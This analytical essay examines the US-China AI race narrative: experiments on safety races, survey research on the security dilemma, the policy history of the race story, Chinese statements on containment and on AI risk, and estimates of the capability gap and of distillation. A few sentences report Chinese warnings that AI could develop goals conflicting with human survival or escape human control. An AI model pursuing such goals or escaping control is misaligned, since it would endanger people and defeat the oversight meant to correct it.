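The researchers also did not vary the competition itself. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have behaved alone or with less to gain from winning. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and warn against treating the link between one player's move and the next as causal. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in showing that races are dangerous, but the two report their failed predictions plainly.

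They also built a model in which players imitate whichever of four strategies earns more. One strategy always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At the 90 percent maximum, opening with Safe and then copying is the only stable strategy. At 60 percent, opening with Unsafe does better. The model reproduces the broad pattern of the results, though it fits best when players often choose at random. It suggests that a high enough private cost can change how a race begins, even among people who will respond to a rival's unsafe move with their own.

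Role-playing games give more detailed but less controlled evidence of what losers do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act as governments and AI firms. States that are behind near the end often start a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its power and values, and have done so even when the leader had made strong efforts on safety. The runner-up can see an adversary's transformative AI as a threat to its existence even if that AI is well controlled, and players in that position are likely to feel that an attack is justified.

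This complicates the argument that a responsible actor should win the race, because a careful winner can still frighten others into attacking. But the games are not controlled experiments. Players generally portray China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States, and AI firms as less responsible than either. These portrayals show what the players think, but are weak evidence of how China or a real company would behave.

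### Misreading a rival

Players in the laboratory race knew what their rival had just done. Governments have to guess the intentions behind a rival's ambiguous acts, and both sides can make the same mistake. In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had traveled in the Soviet Union, wrote that the distorted Soviet picture of the United States was curiously similar to the American picture of the Soviet Union. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, sees the same mirror image today between American and Chinese officials, who each describe the other country as expansionist and escalatory.

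In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) studied the thinking behind such views of a rival through paired survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. The responses were consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents.

The three political scientists found that seeing the situation through the rival's eyes, as people are usually advised to do, changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, summarizes their result as conditional on what respondents already believed about the adversary, since the same action could lead to either escalation or de-escalation. This makes sense if people infer the rival's view from what they already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks China is peaceful may imagine a worried government in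 Beijing and favor reassurance, while someone who thinks China is bent on domination may imagine a government preparing its next move and want to act first.

Landau-Wells then tested whether people who try to understand another person's fears succeed. She divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated how dangerous they found climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other group estimated the answers of people worried about the same issue. She counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given or might plausibly have given, and compared the results with random guessing.

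Only people who also believed the issue was dangerous did better than chance. The others fell within the right range no more often than random guesses would have, although their wrong answers were closer to the right one. They were trying, but had the wrong idea of what worried people fear. Party and ideology did not explain the difference, and thinking first about the other side's emotions did not significantly improve accuracy. Both sides were fellow citizens with no reason to deceive anyone. Americans who find their own country's AI programs harmless may have at least as much trouble understanding why people in China fear those programs.

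Abbe discusses experiments in which imagining a rival's view made people behave worse. Jason Pierce and colleagues found that taking another person's perspective helped people find shared interests when they were cooperating, but drew their attention to threats when they were competing. Competitors then felt a need to protect themselves from a selfish opponent, which gave them a justification for unethical conduct. They became more willing to lie to that opponent and to deceive in unrelated matters. In another experiment, Chinese students sent a partner more money after taking the partner's perspective in a cooperative game, and less in a competitive one. A self-justifying narrative works in a similar way, because a person imagines what a ruthless rival would do and uses that to justify their own conduct.

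More encouragingly, in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective reached larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. But pairs with more empathy, meaning that they felt each other's concerns, had fewer peaceful outcomes. Casler and Groves, whose study Landau-Wells also summarizes, found that taking another's perspective made only Americans with particular partisan leanings more cooperative.

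Being good at seeing another person's view may not reduce suspicion either. In an experiment that Abbe describes, students moved objects in a grid on the instructions of someone who could not see all of them. American students failed to take full account of the other person's view in 24 percent of trials, while Chinese students almost never did. Yet Chinese respondents showed more security-dilemma thinking in the survey by Kertzer and his co-authors. This contrast is only suggestive, because the samples and tasks were very different and a similar grid experiment found comparable biases in British and Taiwanese adults. Abbe recommends actively gathering information about what a rival believes, because only imagining the rival's view can make an existing suspicion worse.

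Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested whether explaining the security dilemma to people makes them feel less threatened. They ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, first in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. One prompt asked respondents to consider that each side's fears feed the other's. Others covered economic interdependence, nuclear weapons and whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, all of which scholars have expected to reduce the problem. None of the prompts appeared to reduce people's sense of threat easily. A short survey prompt is a weak treatment, and years of diplomacy might do more, but the result gives little support to the hope that officials will calm the public on both sides just by describing the dilemma.

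According to *The Damocles Delusion*, feeling powerful inflates people's perception of threats, so a lead may not make them feel safer. In experiments in the United States, rising power increased perceived threat compared with declining power. In American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, a sense of US power likewise went with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this applies to AI, leaders who believe they are ahead may find new reasons for alarm, as Trump seemed to when he put off the vetting order.

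Fear of a national rival can affect behavior when money is at stake, too. In *War or Peace*, 320 students from the United States, China and Japan played a two-person game designed to study preemptive strikes. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Knowing the opponent's nationality was enough to make a difference, without any personal quarrel.

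### The missing experiment on AI race framing

None of these surveys was about AI. The most direct test of a race narrative would be to describe AI development as a race to some respondents but not to others, then compare the two groups' support for safety rules. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a closely related conjoint experiment in seven countries. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features that vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. On average, respondents preferred AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation, whatever AI was being used for. They also preferred government to private authority, and international to national regulation. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result there was not statistically significant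 (*p* = 0.072). Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the public is not unusually hostile to rules in China and the United States, the two countries at the center of the race story.

People who accept less innovation may still object to letting a rival country win. A better test would offer everyone the same safety rule, such as a month of testing before release. One group would read nothing about competitors, a second would read that a foreign developer was close behind, and a third would read the best available estimates of the gap and of the delay the rule would cause. If support was lower in the second group than in the other two, the race story would have reduced it by leaving out how much of the lead the rule would give up. If support was also low in the third group, people might have a considered preference for keeping the lead that more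 information would not change.

Researchers would also need to ask respondents what they believed about the rival before and after reading a race story. Otherwise they could not tell whether the story had made the rival seem more dangerous or had only given people a respectable reason for a view they already held.

### From small stakes to AI developers and states

In the laboratory race, a setback cost the player who suffered it a few pounds and harmed no one else. A serious AI accident could harm customers, bystanders and competing developers. It is unclear whether this difference would make developers more or less careful than the players. A developer that does not bear most of the harm has less reason to be careful than a player who risks losing the whole prize. But many people hold back more when others would suffer, as most traders did in the vaccine markets when their refusal affected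 the outcome.

The laboratory race also made losing safer than it would be in reality. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who stayed Safe in the first round and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would lose a nine-round race by half a step and keep about 17 points. Two always-Unsafe players would tie and keep an average of 7 points. In a real race, the winner's disaster could still harm the developer that came second, so that developer has more reason to care how the winner behaves.

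The vaccine markets are a better model of harm to outsiders but a worse model of the AI industry, because a trader in FULL was perfectly replaceable, while there are few frontier developers and their models are not identical. If one company delays a release, others may change when they release theirs. In that respect, frontier developers resemble the traders in SINGLE and MULTI, whose refusal could reduce the harm. Most of those traders refused to trade for a tiny gain, but developers have much larger gains to consider. The effect of beliefs still seems likely to carry over. People traded more when they thought that others would trade anyway, and a chief executive who hears every week that a rival is about to catch up may feel replaceable even when the company could make a difference.

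For foreign policy, at least, research gives only modest support to the idea that executives and ministers are harder to sway than students and online volunteers. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences. In three large experiments, he and his colleagues also found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favor hawkish choices, whether or not the group had a leader. In another experiment, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. None of these experiments was about AI companies, but they suggest that a board or a national security council may not correct a mistaken first impression of a rival.

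Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that people who decide intuitively lean toward retaliation and displays of resolve, while people who analyze carefully favor diplomacy. A race that leaves less time for decisions could therefore encourage the responses that keep it going.

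The size of any effect is much harder to generalize from the laboratory to real developers than its direction. Survey experimenters have found that treatments usually have smaller effects when a scenario contains more detail, and a real release decision involves many details, including test results, legal advice, customers and staff who may object. Real developers also have weeks or months to find out why a rival acted as it did, while laboratory players had at most two minutes per move and no way to ask. The volunteers who answered one Unsafe move with another were acting on impulse. A company can restrain that impulse or write it into its rules, as some have done with clauses that let them drop safeguards when a competitor drops its own.

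## How the story of a US-China race spread

Americans began talking widely about an AI race with China in 2017. That July, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed immediately, according to the publication Transformer. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

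Some of the competitive language came from China. In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted the aim of China's AI plan to build a "first-mover advantage", alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Australia's Lowy Institute quotes another passage from the plan, on integrating AI with "the economy, society and national defence". American officials had some reason to read this as a challenge, but the plan described competition over an industry, in which a country can come second and still do well. Within seven years, prominent Americans were describing a contest for AGI that would leave the loser permanently behind.

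### From a worry to a program

Zuckerberg gave his 2018 warning about falling behind China while testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". The senators were asking about privacy, and the warning let him argue against strict rules without having to defend Facebook's conduct. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

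Military officials and contractors soon made similar arguments. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Responsible Statecraft also quotes the commission's complaint that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed".

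The commission turned this worry into policy proposals. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI providers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but remained well short of a fivefold rise.

The commission got more of what it wanted on export controls. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the research center CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. This is the best-documented step in the story's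 spread, because people from one small circle recommended a policy, entered government and helped carry it out. Their path shows that they had influence, but they may also have been sincere and even right.

### The race becomes winner-takes-all

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the chip controls, and three ideas then became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas were essentially the dominance doctrine, under which whoever falls behind cannot catch up. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

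Two essays in 2024 spread the winner-takes-all version of the story. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and that the free world's survival was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research organization RAND. Allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits for becoming liberal democracies, and confront those that did not with superior AI-enhanced armed forces.

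Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted a peaceful outcome, but they expected it to come after victory. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's advice to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. This ordering made the story harder to challenge, because anyone who proposed talks while the result was in doubt appeared to be proposing them too early.

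By then, many people had a financial stake in the story. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that whichever country integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Transformer puts Palantir's defense contracts at up to $10 billion. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Anthropic had made a similar argument to investors, but about companies rather than countries. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

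### One premise, opposite policies

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below it linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day before.

The Trump administration kept the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China but changed the policy. Biden's officials had tried to preserve the lead by limiting who could buy American technology, through chip controls and a "diffusion rule" that restricted access for countries around the world. By October 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's priority was to export the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and AI models. Its July 2025 action plan, titled *Winning the Race*, promised to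 remove regulations at home. Deregulating American companies is compatible with restricting a rival, but limiting sales abroad and promoting them are different strategies for staying ahead. The claim that America must win gives no reason by itself to prefer either strategy.

Companies have used the idea of a race with China just as flexibly. *Against racing to AGI* mentions OpenAI's argument that rules on copyrighted training material would hurt the United States in the race. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who wants to build a 9-gigawatt data center in Utah over residents' opposition, as saying on CNN that people who wanted China to take over should "just stop building data centers". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that people can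 get almost any proposal through by linking it to China.

The race story has coexisted with some cooperation. In September 2026, Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed the same month to set up a formal dialogue on AI. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of what he now calls super intelligence, but urged care with its "bad elements", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Trump seems to treat guardrails as compatible with winning, so long as no international body imposes them.

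### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge and co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric with Cave, has made the most sustained case against the story. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the race for a decisive strategic advantage began largely as a Western fiction. On his account, Americans credited China with an ambition it had not shown and could create a real race by acting on that belief. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which he wrote that year with the independent researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, argued that the only race to AGI was between American companies, which pointed to China to justify it. A 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors traced how the technology industry had used the story to promote export controls, military partnerships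 and lighter regulation. Transformer based much of its history on that paper.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the word "fiction" can suggest. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI could plausibly reach a stage at which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He mainly disputes the picture of China as a competitor for that advantage. He does not deny ordinary rivalry in AI, and his own 2019 slides show China seeking an early lead. Whether China has since joined the race for AGI is a separate question, which depends more on its spending and plans than on the origins of the American story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, finds that the comparison with the Soviet rivalry can also be challenged in many ways.

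### Using the race to resist regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, leaves aside whether "arms race" is the right metaphor and examines how people use it. He gives the name Regulation Sacrifice to the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. The view rests on three assumptions:

1. A lead gained through deregulation will last.
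2. Safety rules slow development substantially.
3. Racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance.

The argument depends on all three assumptions. If rivals catch up within months, the country gives up protection for a brief advantage. If the rules cause little delay, dropping them gains little. And if unregulated models help attackers build biological weapons or get out of control, the country may be less safe even while it leads. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. His evidence against the second is the least direct, because much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Studies of those rules found generally small effects on competitiveness, but a long pre-release test of an AI model could set a developer back more, relative to its lead, than a pollution limit sets back a carmaker.

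He also describes how the argument reinforces itself across borders. Each country cites the other's speed as a reason to drop its own safeguards, and both become more exposed to the same technology. One of his American examples is OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race. The moratorium, which did not become law, was part of a huge budget bill, so the vote is a poor measure of how many members the race argument had persuaded.

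*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a close reading of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings, identifies a contradiction in the industry's case. Industry witnesses call AI inevitable but also so fragile that anything beyond light regulation could make it stagnate. Both claims can hold if there is a foreign rival, because AI could stagnate in America and still advance elsewhere. A senator who proposes a rule then seems to be choosing who will build AI. Chatham House notes that people often answer calls for a slowdown with this kind of argument.

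### Interests, motives and causes

In material entered in the House record in April 2025, the AI Now Institute (2025) identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as the story's loudest promoters. According to Responsible Statecraft, the same people are often driven by both a desire for profit and a desire to keep America militarily strong. Its example is the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt funds.

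Critics of the story also have interests. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy. Abiri teaches at Peking University's law school and has affiliations at Yale and in Singapore. Common Dreams calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" on a page that also asks readers for donations toward a $125,000 target to support its fight against billionaires. These interests do not refute the critics' arguments, any more than Palantir's contracts refute Karp's.

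Who funds people is an especially poor guide to what they believe. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that criticizes this network and discloses the connection. The foundation has supported institutions that helped to shape the race strategy and a critic of that strategy. Transformer's criticism is also less independent than it looks, because its editor and the article's author co-wrote the paper on which the article relies.

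Public statements show who made an argument, when, and for which policy, but motive is harder to establish because a sincere speaker and a cynical one can use the same words. The most informative cases are arguments that go against the speaker's interests. If a chief executive cited China in support of a rule that hurt the company's own sales, that would be fairly good evidence of sincerity. Amodei's support for chip controls is not evidence of this kind, because the controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That does not show he is insincere, since people can believe arguments that benefit them. Private messages or internal memos would be better evidence of motive than speeches.

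The order of events can rule out some causes. Wang addressed the House subcommittee in July 2023, so his testimony cannot have won Scale its 2022 deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation was planned in advance, so the release can hardly have prompted it, though it strengthened later calls for deregulation. Most of the other causal links are less certain. The Pentagon might have asked for more money because AI was improving, even if nobody had mentioned China. To measure the story's effect, researchers would have to compare similar bills whose supporters did and did not mention China, or find officials who changed their minds after hearing the argument.

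### The Chinese story of containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators tell their own story, in which the United States is trying to hold China back. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), an article for the news site Huanqiu, Zhang wrote that certain Western countries were using technology blockades to contain others. Zhang thinks this has increased global uncertainty and safety risks. The article refers to "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for guarding a few sensitive technologies tightly.

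This describes American policy fairly well. Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials concluded in January 2025 that the administration had calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. China's drive for self-reliance also follows naturally, since a country that depends on foreign chips can lose its supply overnight. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to seek a fully self-reliant semiconductor supply chain.

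Containment is a weaker reason for developing AI as fast as possible, but Chinese writers also treat speed as a national necessity. Yu (2026), who heads a state research academy, repeated Xi's message that accelerating AI development is a strategic question for the country. The article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), appeared in May in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The scholar Di Dongsheng (2025) also borrowed military language in *China's AI Strategy*, using Mao's revolutionary slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside for an article on strategic competition with the United States.

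The American and Chinese stories reinforce each other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States tightens its controls and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Phenomenal World suggests that the chip restrictions may have pushed Chinese companies to innovate rather than holding them back. If so, American officials can cite China's progress to justify tougher controls, which Chinese officials can then cite to justify faster progress.

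This suspicion extends to warnings about safety. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, argues that defining AI risk has become part of the strategic contest. According to the version published in the Inquirer, American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The article is unusually even-handed, since it also treats China's own slogan, "AI safety is a global public good", as a challenge to Western dominance. Chinese state media are less even-handed. When Amodei proposed slower AI development in September 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted two experts who both warned against using AI to preserve one country's advantage. Their agreement is weak evidence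 of what Chinese experts think, because a state newspaper chooses whom to quote.

### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi published a much darker essay on the technology itself, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

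The Qiushi essay had precedents. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator, in an interview that China Daily ran as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials, including a call to prevent "risks beyond human control". MIRI, an American institute, has a reason to look for such statements because it wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Still, the Qiushi essay makes it harder to claim that nobody with standing in China takes the danger seriously.

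Its effect on policy is uncertain. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for a slowdown. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step toward self-improvement that could set off an intelligence explosion. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* offers a possible explanation: Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, so they can prepare for a loss of control without concluding that they should stop. Amodei similarly warns of grave danger but wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

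## Checking the premises: the size of the gap and what each side wants

Amodei's limit on how much democracies can slow down depends on the size of the American lead, because he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if democracies exceed that limit. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead consists of, since one country can have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

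The race story combines three factual claims: China is close behind, it has the same goal, and American restraint would let it take the lead. People tend to accept or reject all three, although the evidence for each is different.

### How far behind China is

The smallest widely used estimate of the gap comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cited this figure as a reason for American anxiety.

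The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent with no change in the votes.

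On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, by about the same margin, and such smaller versions do quite a bit worse on some other tests. So models with similar Arena scores can still differ widely on hard tasks.

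Other researchers measure the gap by how many months ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The estimated size of the gap still depends on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its tests in advance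 and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model correctly.

Lags also vary by skill. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in cyber skills. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cyber skills. In 2025, the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, was six to ten months.

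A short lag can mean a large difference in capability if the leader has just improved sharply. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding rankings, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two government institutes published within days, found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws. The strongest American models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

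By late November the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it might reach nine months. The article cited an index on which the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though the index had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models.

The gap is widest in computing power. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind.

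### How a follower gains from the leader

One reason is distillation, which in this debate means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. A follower can skip much of this process by training on the finished solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

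In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the alleged offense as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges to a campaign by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

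Anthropic counted the exchanges itself and decided which ones were distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that Anthropic also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Elon Musk told an American court that distillation is "standard practice" among AI companies, and Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, contrasts his remark with the talk of theft.

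Even an accurate count would not show how much the Chinese models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the February campaigns very mixed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models are a fine way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that Chinese progress would slow substantially without them.

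Followers also save money by copying methods that others have shown to work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI points out that leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

Access to American chips is a third source of help. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If American developers slowed down and released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to distill, but the chips in Thailand would work as well as before.

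### ChinaTalk's estimate

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. The article calls this practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader.

The estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure of about seven months for the lag. IFP had calculated from past trends that 16 times the computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. Adding 6.5 months to the observed lag gives 13 to 14 months.

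If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, recovering half the lead is like having four times as much computing power. This fits fairly well with Epoch AI's separate, low-confidence guess that distillation lets developers get several times more out of the same computing power. But Epoch AI based its guess partly on the same DeepSeek experiments, in which the savings were several-fold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test, so four is a rough average of very uneven results.

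Converting a computing advantage into months of lead is riskier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that a fivefold national advantage would produce a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country divides its chips among many companies. If a 16-fold advantage were actually worth close to seven months, drafting would have little left to explain.

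ChinaTalk's headline numbers also seem to omit two of its own adjustments. The article adds two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models private for months, which would make the present lead about nine months. ChinaTalk also suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months from distillation.

### Whether a slower leader slows its follower

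Suppose that the United States develops AI at half speed for a year, starting seven months ahead. It then makes six months' worth of normal progress. What happens to its lead depends on how far Chinese progress depends on American progress:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US | Chinese progress in the year | US lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 1 month |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 4 months |
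| All | 6 months' worth | 7 months |

Amodei's warning corresponds to the first row. Nobody has measured the share, and the effect would be delayed because Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from models already on sale.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If American companies gave up some of their computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. By IFP's conversion, giving up half their computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. If they instead kept developing at full speed but held each new model back for six more months of safety testing, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side might therefore not change much, though Chinese products could nearly match the American models on sale.

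Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead much less. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the testing and disclosure rules under discussion in late 2025 would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. If a 2 percent higher cost means 2 percent less computing power, the lead would shrink by about three days, using IFP's conversion. The estimate came from informal conversations with people at AI companies, but even if it were ten times too low, the lead would shrink by only about a month.

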